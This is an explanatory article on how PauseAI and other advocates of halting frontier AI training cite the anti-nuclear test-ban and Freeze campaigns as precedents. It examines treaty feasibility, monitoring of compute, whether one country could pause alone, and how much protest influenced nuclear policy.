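# How PauseAI and other pause advocates use the anti-nuclear movement as a precedent

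## PauseAI and the anti-nuclear campaigns it is compared with

PauseAI is an international network of mostly volunteer campaigners who want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely. It began in the Netherlands in 2023. Its members lobby politicians, protest outside AI companies and argue for a treaty that would bind every country. They and other pause advocates point to nuclear weapons as a precedent because governments racing to build a dangerous technology agreed to limit it while large numbers of people were protesting. The comparison is mainly with two campaigns, the movement against nuclear weapons testing in the 1950s and early 1960s and the American campaign of the early 1980s for a "freeze" on the nuclear arms race.

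### The organization and its leaders

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI's *About Us* gives his reason as the existential risk from AI, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control from humans. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from advanced technology, had published an open letter calling for a six-month stop to the training of the largest AI models. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces PauseAI's demand to that letter.

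PauseAI held its first protest on May 23, 2023, outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels, with seven people. In an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), Meindertsma said he had chosen a place where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was due to speak. He had also tipped off a journalist, who talked with the group for half an hour and wrote about them for Politico. In its press release for the protest, PauseAI (2023) urged governments to hold an international summit on the dangers of AI. Britain hosted one at Bletchley Park that November, and PauseAI protested outside it.

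The group was still small in April 2024, when Meindertsma said in the same interview that its largest protest so far had drawn perhaps 20 people. In February 2026, PauseAI and groups concerned about present-day harms from AI held a march in London that drew about 300, according to da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, which calls it the largest AI safety protest up to that date. The paper also reports that PauseAI by then had a presence in more than 15 countries and had spent less than $600,000 since its founding. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days in September 2026, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction. Signing up takes little commitment, and the next large march, which Anadolu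 Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* covered in November, drew hundreds of people.

Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who had built up the French chapter, took over from Meindertsma as leader in December 2025. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* announced his appointment as chief executive of PauseAI Global, which coordinates the national groups. Meindertsma chairs its board. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, directs PauseAI UK.

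The American group, PauseAI US, is a separate organization with its own history. Holly Elmore, previously an animal welfare activist, founded it and was still its executive director in April 2026, when Goldman (2026) profiled the protest groups in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. In Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, she explains that after the open letter she saw an approach that nobody was trying. Her group also wants an international treaty to pause frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time. But in 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement from the group's current leadership. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* cites a rule that campaigners may condemn people's actions but never their character, which PauseAI counts as part of its commitment to nonviolence. Elmore takes a harder line and has written that it is wrong to work for the AI companies and wrong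 to defend them. Several people who replied to PauseAI's statement disliked her methods but still thought the rule too strict. Below, "PauseAI" means the international organization, and PauseAI US appears under its own name.

### What the pause would cover

The demand concerns training, the stage at which a developer produces a model by running huge amounts of data through specialized chips. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. A system would count as more powerful if it met any one of three tests:

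- it has more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
- people expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

That threshold is now out of date. Every leading model of late 2026 is far beyond GPT-4, so a halt at that level would rule out training anything comparable to the systems in everyday use. By November 2025, as Transformer reported, PauseAI was asking for a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". This wording does not go out of date in the same way, but it doesn't specify which systems count as the most powerful or who decides.

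PauseAI exempts narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, and gives the example of image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Smaller general models could also go ahead, though some would need permission. Under the 2024 proposal, an international agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters, a thousandth of the level at which the halt would apply. Existing systems would stay in use, since the proposal is aimed at new training. Meindertsma said that current models would also have remained legal under the Future of Life Institute's letter. However, the agency would also have to approve deployments, and it would refuse models with dangerous capabilities.

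PauseAI wants the pause to last until developers know how to build such systems safely and the systems are under democratic control. It sets no end date. In 2024 Meindertsma described the safety condition as "provably safe", by which he meant a mathematical guarantee against outcomes such as an AI that nobody can shut down or one that helps to create a biological weapon. Greenberg asked what the proof would consist of, given that an AI that can find security holes in software can serve attackers as well as defenders. Meindertsma conceded that he did not know exactly how to define the standard, and was not convinced that anyone could build a system that met it. Greenberg then objected that a developer would have no clear criterion for starting again. Meindertsma replied that a democratic society can reverse a pause whenever it chooses, but nobody can reverse the arrival of superhuman AI.

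That answer explains why he would rather err on the side of stopping, but it does not supply the missing criterion. The omission matters more because PauseAI accepts in its written proposal that the problem of making advanced AI reliably do what people intend may have no solution. In that case it would never allow the training to resume, so what it calls a pause could be permanent.

PauseAI has changed its emphasis on whether one country should pause alone. In its 2024 proposal, it urged individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately, while acknowledging that no country would hold back for long if its rivals did not. In 2026 da Rui and Fournes described the demand as a binding international treaty and "never a unilateral pause". The anti-nuclear campaigns faced the same choice between asking their own government to stop and asking all the nuclear powers to stop together.

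### The campaign against nuclear testing, 1954–1963

The test-ban campaign grew out of fear of fallout, the radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion that wind and rain bring down elsewhere. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The blast was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. In April 1954, Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing.

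Over the next few years the worry spread to people who lived nowhere near a test site. Scientists were finding strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in milk. The body stores it in bone, as it does calcium, and growing children take up the most. In 1957 American activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) to press for an end to testing. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists. A few weeks later the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament started in Britain, with the larger aim of getting Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did.

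In 1958, the only three countries that then had nuclear weapons all stopped testing them. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. On October 31 the three governments opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban, and by early November all three had stopped testing. Each had declared that it would not test as long as the others didn't, without a signed agreement or inspectors to check compliance.

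The halt lasted almost three years. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and it did so on September 1. Two months later it set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, still the largest human-made explosion. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests in April 1962. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

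In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. On August 5, 1963, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they had negotiated in Moscow that summer. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It does not ban underground tests, because the parties could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. France and China did not sign, and the United States continued testing underground until 1992.

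### The Nuclear Freeze, 1980–1987

The arsenals kept growing through the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1980 relations between Washington and Moscow were worsening again. That year Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft that carry them. In *Freeze AI!*, an article for The Nation, Lovely (2026) stresses that the halt was to be mutual, because Forsberg believed that most people stayed away from campaigns that focused on a single weapon or asked only one side to act.

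The proposal first went to voters in 1980, in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and other local peace activists put it on the ballot, and 59 percent voted in favor. The same districts voted for Ronald Reagan, a longtime critic of arms control who won the presidency that year. His administration then gave the campaign much to criticize. One defense official said the country could fully recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years, and that everybody would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around".

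On June 12, 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York in support of a nuclear freeze. It was the largest protest in American history at the time. More referendums followed, most of them that autumn, in states and cities with about a third of the American electorate. The freeze won nearly everywhere, and Arizona was the only state to reject it. By then, Lovely writes, the coalition included retired admirals, labor unions, Hollywood celebrities and advocates of a balanced budget, and the Catholic bishops were among its most important backers.

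In August 1982 a freeze resolution lost in the U.S. House of Representatives by two votes. On May 4, 1983, the House passed one by 278 to 149, after adding a provision that the freeze would lapse if reductions in weapons did not follow within a set time. The Senate rejected its own version that October, so the resolution never took effect. In November the first of a new group of American missiles arrived in Western Europe, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the negotiations on missiles of that type.

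The talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader. On December 8, 1987, he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which required both countries to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles under mutual inspection. The treaty went beyond Forsberg's proposal by eliminating existing weapons, but it still let both countries test, produce and deploy other nuclear weapons. It therefore fell far short of the freeze, which no agreement ever put into force.

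### Moratorium, arms control and disarmament

People who appeal to this history sometimes conflate moratoriums, arms control and disarmament. A moratorium is a halt to some activity, usually meant to be temporary, that governments agree on or simply declare. An example is the halt to testing from 1958 to 1961, which any of the three governments could end with an announcement. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons. The 1963 treaty is an example, since it was a binding agreement that restricted where countries could test but did not require them to dismantle any warheads. Disarmament means getting rid of weapons. The 1987 treaty is the nearest example in this sequence, but it was only partial disarmament because it eliminated one class of missiles, left the much larger long-range arsenals in place and let each side keep the warheads from the missiles it gave up.

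In these terms, a pause on AI would be a moratorium in the form of a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes describe their goal as a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with a standing body to enforce it and verification that each party is complying, neither of which the 1958 test moratorium had. PauseAI's proposal has no equivalent of disarmament, since nobody would have to destroy existing models. In this it resembles the Freeze, which would have stopped the arms race but left both arsenals in place.

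Pause advocates use the nuclear record in three ways. First, they cite the treaties as evidence that rival governments can agree to a halt and check on one another. PauseAI makes this comparison most readily, and its 2024 proposal asks for an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Second, they cite the protests as evidence that public pressure moves governments, although how much protest contributed to the nuclear agreements is disputed. PauseAI shares the belief in public pressure, but da Rui and Fournes take their historical example of how to build a movement from the American civil rights movement. Third, they take the form of their demand, a simple call for everyone to stop, from the test moratorium and the Freeze. Lovely's article, which comes from outside PauseAI, makes the fullest argument of this kind. Campaigners have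 already adopted the word "freeze", and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on October 20, 2026.

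## Nuclear treaties as evidence that a pause is possible

PauseAI makes the argument from treaties most fully in *The Feasibility of a Pause*, a web page for people who doubt that governments would agree to a pause. It argues that governments have restricted dangerous technologies many times. Its examples include the Montreal Protocol's ban on chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, and the 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning. Its nuclear examples are the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). PauseAI credits the NPT and other nuclear agreements with dissuading many countries from seeking the bomb, shrinking arsenals since the 1990s and avoiding nuclear war. It uses the IAEA as a template for a body that would evaluate the safety of the largest AI models.

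Meindertsma gave a shorter version in July 2025, when he still led PauseAI. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, he reasons as follows:

1. Building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at practically everything, is probably harder than building a nuclear bomb.
2. Governments can prevent countries from building nuclear bombs.
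3. So they could probably prevent countries from building superintelligence.

A difficult project may still be easy to hide, so difficulty alone does not show that governments could stop superintelligence. Meindertsma therefore adds that building it would take an immense amount of computing power, and that the chips come from a handful of interdependent companies. On this account, governments could stop superintelligence as they can stop bombs, because both require something scarce and physical that outsiders can monitor.

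Nobody knows how hard superintelligence is to build, because nobody has done it. Training a leading model already takes thousands of specialized chips, which puts it beyond most countries. But the difficulty is falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that better algorithms and data rapidly raise what developers can get from a given amount of computation. A bomb, by contrast, still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, however good its design. Scher and his coauthors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt, and they wrote the paper to show what a treaty could contain.

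### What the treaties achieved

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear material. In return, the five promise to work toward disarmament, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

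In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record in limiting the spread of the bomb impressive by historical standards. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* treats the same record as proof of failure, because four more countries have acquired the bomb since the treaty. That count is a little unfair, because Israel probably had a bomb by 1967, before the treaty was signed, and Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty and went on to build a bomb.

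The article is more persuasive when it argues that most American allies did without the bomb because they believed the United States would defend them, and that South Korea and Japan are now reconsidering because they are less sure. If so, Meindertsma is right that governments can keep others from building bombs, but they did it with alliances as well as a treaty. An AI treaty would need its own inducements. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions on countries that don't join.

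A larger difficulty is that the NPT let the countries that were ahead keep their weapons. An AI pause would have to stop the leading countries themselves, above all the United States and China. The first attempt to do that with nuclear technology failed. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it. PauseAI nonetheless joined a coalition inspired by the plan, according to *CBPAI*, a post recruiting volunteers for the coalition.

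Later agreements between the superpowers did limit their arsenals, but they were slow to negotiate and have not lasted. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 took nine years to negotiate, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a draft AI treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. START's last successor, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. According to Chatham House, this leaves the American and Russian arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years.

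On November 19, 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps toward limiting arsenals. China has less reason than the others to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China might resist an AI pause for a similar reason if it expected the pause to keep it in second place.

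The NPT is in trouble too. In May 2026 its review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. The immediate dispute was over a paragraph about Iran, but *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognized nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

PauseAI's claim about the 1990s still holds. The arsenals shrank, and two hostile governments let each other's inspectors look at their most closely guarded weapons. However, PauseAI wants a halt with no end date, and the limits on the largest arsenals ended after relations between the United States and Russia broke down.

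The Biological Weapons Convention is a worse precedent than PauseAI's list suggests. PauseAI mentions that 185 states signed it. The Soviet Union was among the first, in 1972, but it was then beginning a massive expansion of its own biological weapons program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. An organization called Biopreparat ran a hidden network of laboratories, test sites and factories. Chas (2022) writes that the extent of the violation came to light only in the 1990s.

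Britain's original draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site verification and a ban on research. American and Soviet negotiators deleted both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives. Scher and colleagues think that an AI agreement would need both provisions. The Soviet program is a reason not to judge a treaty by how many countries signed it, but it also supports PauseAI's view that a pause needs inspectors.

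### Monitoring uranium and monitoring chips

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Centrifuges raise that share to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. Meindertsma says countries can get centrifuges, but surveillance and safety checks come with them. He wants the same terms for AI chips, with buyers accepting supervision and agreeing not to train models that are too large or too powerful.

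Chips suit this treatment because few companies can make the best ones. PauseAI points to ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns; TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the most advanced chips; and Nvidia in the United States, which designs them. PauseAI calls Nvidia the only designer of the most advanced chips, which is an overstatement, since Google trains its models on its own chips. Manufacturing is a real bottleneck, though. Scher (2025) estimates in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories in the world make the central component of these chips, so inspectors could track everything that leaves them.

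Large data centers are also hard to hide. One H100, a common Nvidia chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a center with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

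The parallel with uranium fails once the inspectors are inside the building. They can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it, but a chip is physically the same whether its owner is running a permitted model or training a forbidden one. They would have to find out what the chip is doing, and Scher describes three ways to try:

- The chips could report their own workloads. However, a government that owns the chips could tamper with them.
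- Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips. During training, the groups have to exchange large amounts of data at every step, whereas running a finished model requires little exchange. This would stop working if developers learned to train over slow connections.
- Owners could declare what they had computed, and inspectors could repeat a small part of it elsewhere to see whether the results matched.

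Scher says this research is at an early stage. He is also unsure whether inspectors could find small data centers, or stop both superpowers from setting aside some chips for secret projects.

Even well-tested inspection methods fail if a government keeps the inspectors out. In 2023, Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* called the IAEA's safeguards work extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and counted Iran among the successes. In June 2025, Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. By September 2026, the IAEA had been unable to see Iran's highly enriched uranium for more than a year. Four Western governments complained in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the IAEA had also had no access to any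 declared Iranian nuclear facility since June.

Scher cites the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in the summer of 2025 as a precedent for using force, as a last resort, against a country that develops dangerous AI. He did not yet know how effective the strikes had been. The agency lost track of the uranium at about the same time, so a government that bombs a suspected site may afterwards know less about what remains.

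PauseAI also wants its agency to judge whether a model is safe, which is a different task from the IAEA's work of accounting for nuclear material. There is no measure of a model's safety that governments accept as they accept enrichment levels.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept the comparison between chips and uranium but think the important similarities end there. A country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade material, so a treaty can permit one and forbid the other. They see no such boundary in AI, because a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

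Pause advocates can reply that they would limit AI systems by scale, whatever their purpose. Inspectors could check scale, but the limit would prevent the benefits of stronger AI along with the dangers. It would also require limits on research, since better algorithms would let developers build stronger models within the computation limit.

Scher thinks a ban on that research is one of the weakest parts of the plan. He is somewhat reassured that few people are involved, perhaps one or two thousand technical staff at the top AI companies, whom inspectors could interview. But he warns that this would no longer help much if AI systems did most of the research. Inspectors would then have to work out what people were using existing models for. AI models already speed up the development of their successors, so this problem is closer than it was when he spoke in 2025.

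Klyman and Piliero also argue that AI is much easier to transfer than nuclear technology. Reactors, centrifuges and scientists are conspicuous when they cross borders, whereas a model is a file that nobody can recall once its developer has released it openly. Others can then remove its safeguards with a little further training. A pause would meet this objection by preventing more dangerous models from being built, but it could never be allowed to fail, because a single release would put such a model beyond control. The Washington Free Beacon argues that it is already too late, since hackers have used openly available models to attack Taiwanese government websites. However, those are existing models, which PauseAI would leave in use.

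The commercial stakes are also higher for AI. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most advanced AI. The market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned was worth about $10 billion at the time, Scher says, and in August 2025 Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion. The first figure is annual sales and the second is share value, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain. PauseAI replies that the abolition of slavery also went against strong economic interests. Abolition shows that such interests can lose, but it took many decades and, in the United States, a civil war.

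PauseAI adds that it is "not going against a lot of companies that can lobby" or trying to regulate products people already use. The companies may be few, but they are among the richest in the world, and investors value them largely for products they have not built yet. A few large companies can also organize more easily than thousands of small ones. McNamara, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, calls AI "a fierce battleground in US domestic politics", with constant lobbying for and against regulation.

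Governments also have more reason to keep developing AI than they had to keep building bigger bombs. Beyond a certain size, a bigger bomb has little military use. Klyman and Piliero say that AI is different partly because its advantages do not level off. Scher, however, argues that a bomb gives its owner an advantage over an enemy, but a superintelligence that its makers could not control would kill them too, so nobody gains by building it first. A government that believed this would have every reason to stop, but many do not currently believe it, and Scher says that AI is not yet universally seen as dangerous in the way that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are.

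Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas a pause would have to begin before anyone had built a superintelligence. The closest precedent on PauseAI's list is human cloning, which about 60 countries have banned fully or partly. There has been no verified case of a cloned human. But few governments or companies ever wanted to clone people, and many want more powerful AI.

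PauseAI's reply to readers who think AI resembles the cases in which no good treaty emerged is that "everything that ever happened had a first time". This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a treaty is impossible because there has never been one like it, but it gives no reason to expect this one. It also fits poorly with a list of precedents meant to show that such treaties are common. Scher claims less from the same history. He says that governments have done similar things "to some extent", which is enough to show that the idea isn't crazy, but he warns his audience not to conclude that an AI treaty would be "a super normal thing". He thinks the most obvious thing missing is political will.

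### Whether one country could pause alone

PauseAI has given conflicting answers about who needs to stop. On its feasibility page, it says that a ban "just in the US (and even just in California)" would pause the development of cutting-edge models. It adds that China and the rest of the world "seem pretty far behind", so they could join a treaty somewhat later. In an earlier draft, PauseAI called an American ban "the urgent thing". But Meindertsma told Corporate Crime Reporter that nobody can expect individual nations to pause, because they would get left behind in the race.

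An American ban might well stop the most advanced work for a while, as the page says, and still be unacceptable to any American government, as Meindertsma's reasoning implies. The Washington Free Beacon attacks a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on these grounds. The bill would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, which the article calls unilateral disarmament that would let other countries overtake American companies.

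The effect of an American ban depends on how far ahead the US is, and China is no longer "pretty far behind". Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, and a year later the gap is still only months. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from that level to superintelligence. Even if the US and China both halted, another country would probably reach the same level within a couple of years unless the halt was enforced elsewhere too.

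PauseAI expects a government that recognized the danger to treat it as a national security issue and press other countries to stop too. If the American government paused first, it would have about six months to get China to join before losing its lead.

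## Anti-nuclear protest as evidence that public pressure works

The treaties show that governments can restrain a dangerous technology when they want to, and PauseAI's organizers expect public pressure to make them want to. PauseAI's leaders seldom cite the anti-nuclear movement as a precedent, even though it brought a million people onto the streets of New York and a major arms treaty followed. People who study the period disagree about how much the protests contributed to the treaty.

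### How the organizers expect pressure to work

Meindertsma regards protest as a small part of what PauseAI does. He says volunteer lobbying, which outsiders rarely see, produced most of PauseAI's results, and that he spent far more time emailing and meeting politicians and journalists than protesting. He built a tool to help volunteers write to their representatives and ran workshops on how to do it. Protests bring press coverage and new volunteers, who can then lobby. They also help PauseAI get meetings, because politicians can see that it represents a larger group. Meindertsma's model is Greenpeace, which has combined protest and lobbying for decades.

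PauseAI UK's best-known result came from this kind of lobbying. In August 2025, more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. DeepMind had not let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but the only evidence is the timing.

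In her 2023 case for public advocacy, Elmore distinguished an "inside game", working within governments and AI companies, from an "outside game", pressuring them from outside. She thought people worried about AI had neglected the outside game. In animal welfare, her previous field, one group targets the meat producer Tyson Foods on social media while another welcomes Tyson's investment in meat grown without slaughter. Elmore thinks companies concede more to moderate groups when a more radical one is also active. Likewise, a demand to pause AI could make licensing or compulsory testing look moderate, so the campaign could do some good even without a pause.

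Her examples of successful advocacy are the abolition of slavery, votes for women, Prohibition and the campaign by Mothers Against Drunk Driving. She grants that the causes of such changes are hard to prove and that other forces contributed. Prohibition is an awkward example for someone who wants a lasting halt, since the United States repealed it after 13 years.

In *Overton window shift amnesia* (June 2026), Elmore argues that people forget how much resistance a cause met before it won. The Overton window is the range of policies that the public and politicians consider acceptable to discuss. She remembers almost none of the older people around her supporting gay marriage in 2000, and thinks many of them have since forgotten objecting to it. She sees the same thing happening with AI. When she began organizing, experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was nearly impossible. Three years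 later, she writes, Americans ranked the danger from AI above abortion and guns as an issue, and the White House had used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's most advanced models, which she calls a partial pause.

Opinion has clearly changed, but Elmore does not show that protest changed it. The partial pause was also brief; Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the models had returned on July 1. The order had restricted access to finished models, whereas PauseAI wants to stop training.

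Neither essay mentions the anti-nuclear movement. Elmore argues mostly from other causes, and da Rui and Fournes take civil rights as their model. At the London march in February 2026, Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organizing director, compared AI with the dawn of nuclear weapons, but according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, her point was that countries can choose to cooperate. Other sympathizers look to the climate movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the scientist Erik Hoel, who thinks "panic, lobbying, and outrage" work for climate activists. The argument from anti-nuclear protest therefore comes mainly from people outside PauseAI's leadership.

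PauseAI also rejects some of the tactics that anti-nuclear groups used. *How to Save the World*, Meyer's paper on movements against nuclear weapons, describes activists who chained themselves to fences, blocked railway tracks and hammered on missile nose cones. Campaigners against nuclear power used similar tactics, and police made more than 1,400 arrests at a 1977 protest against the Seabrook power plant in New Hampshire, as a former member of the group that organized it recalls in Waging Nonviolence (2024). Elmore says in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that PauseAI does not advocate disruption or violence. PauseAI condemned all violence and intimidation in 2026 after an attack whose suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in the group's public chat, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

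This rules out deliberately dividing the work with a more disruptive group. Meyer explains that the test-ban group SANE did this with the Committee for Non-Violent Action, with SANE using conventional politics and the committee taking direct action. If Elmore is right about radical groups, PauseAI might still gain from having a more disruptive group in the movement, even though it condemns the methods.

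### What the anti-nuclear protests achieved

In *Peace Movements and Policy*, Cortright (2024) makes a strong case that the Nuclear Freeze movement influenced the Reagan administration. He is a peace scholar who took part in the movement, and he cites the historian Lawrence Wittner in support. The administration took office determined to expand the nuclear arsenal. Polls soon showed at least 70 percent support for a freeze, and the White House toned down its language and promised to negotiate. In his 1984 State of the Union address, Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Cortright stresses that all this happened before Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so Gorbachev cannot explain the change.

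The movement also won some fights in Congress. The government had planned to build 200 MX missiles, each able to carry ten warheads, and base them across a large part of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, Native American communities, the Mormon Church and peace groups helped defeat the basing plan. Lobbyists in Washington then worked with thousands of activists who pressed their representatives to vote against the missile, and by 1985 Congress had cut the number to 50. Some members of Congress also made their support for the MX conditional on more serious arms talks.

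Cortright acknowledges that the Freeze's main legislative effort achieved little. The freeze resolution grew from 16 lines to 152 as it went through the House, lost nearly all its meaning, and had no substantive effect on the buildup. He also concedes that the arms talks stayed largely deadlocked until Gorbachev came to power.

That deadlock is the best evidence for those who credit Gorbachev. The protests were largest in 1982 and 1983, but the 1987 treaty came only after the Soviet leadership changed. Others credit Reagan, who disliked nuclear weapons long before the Freeze began. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to see the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests that he was thinking about public pressure but also had ideas of his own, since the Freeze would have left both arsenals in place.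 Defenders of the American missiles in Europe add that the Soviet Union had a reason to bargain only because NATO had deployed them. If they are right, stopping the deployment, as the protesters wanted, could have prevented the treaty.

These explanations can each be partly true. Meyer argues that Reagan returned to arms control under pressure from the movement, and that this gave Gorbachev room to pursue reforms that helped end the Cold War. Reed (2024), in *Seismic Impact*, gives Freeze activists part of the credit for the 1987 treaty and adds that Western scientists and doctors influenced Gorbachev's advisers directly. There is fairly good evidence that protest made Reagan more willing to talk, but much weaker evidence that it produced the treaty, which also needed a Soviet leader who wanted one.

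Historians are unlikely to settle whether the protests changed policy from what leaders said. Meyer points out that politicians rarely credit protesters, especially on national security, so their memoirs and interviews are poor evidence. He looks instead for policy changes that are hard to explain without the movement. This method is sensible, but it depends on judging how much other causes can explain.

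The effect of public pressure on the 1963 test ban is also hard to isolate. The treaty banned the tests that the public feared most, which suggests that public pressure shaped it. But the dispute over inspections might have kept underground tests out of the treaty anyway, and the Cuban missile crisis may have given both governments their own reason to negotiate.

Meyer also notes that the number of tests went up after the treaty, because both sides moved them underground. He thinks movements often fade this way, because people see less need to march once a government appears to be dealing with a problem. Pause advocates have reason to worry that a modest AI law could weaken their movement while the training they object to continues.

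### Attempts to measure the effect

Charlie Harrison researched the question on a summer program about existential risk and had joined several AI protests. For each historical case, he estimated how likely the outcome was with the protests and without them, and took the difference as their influence. He estimates that protest added 20 to 40 percentage points to the chance of Reagan's turn towards a freeze and 5 to 15 points to the chance of the treaties that followed.

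The numbers are less exact than they look, because Harrison estimated them after reading about each case for a few hours rather than calculating them from data. He asked readers who knew more to correct him. Reagan never endorsed a freeze, so the first estimate can only refer to his softer language and new interest in negotiating. Harrison also chose cases in which protest might have helped restrain a technology, which leaves out most of the campaigns that failed.

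Even so, his low figure for the treaties fits the history better than the claim that the movement won them. It could also be enough for PauseAI. Elmore argues that advocacy is worth doing even if it only tips the balance between larger forces, because so much is at stake. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone should value even a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of a treaty very highly.

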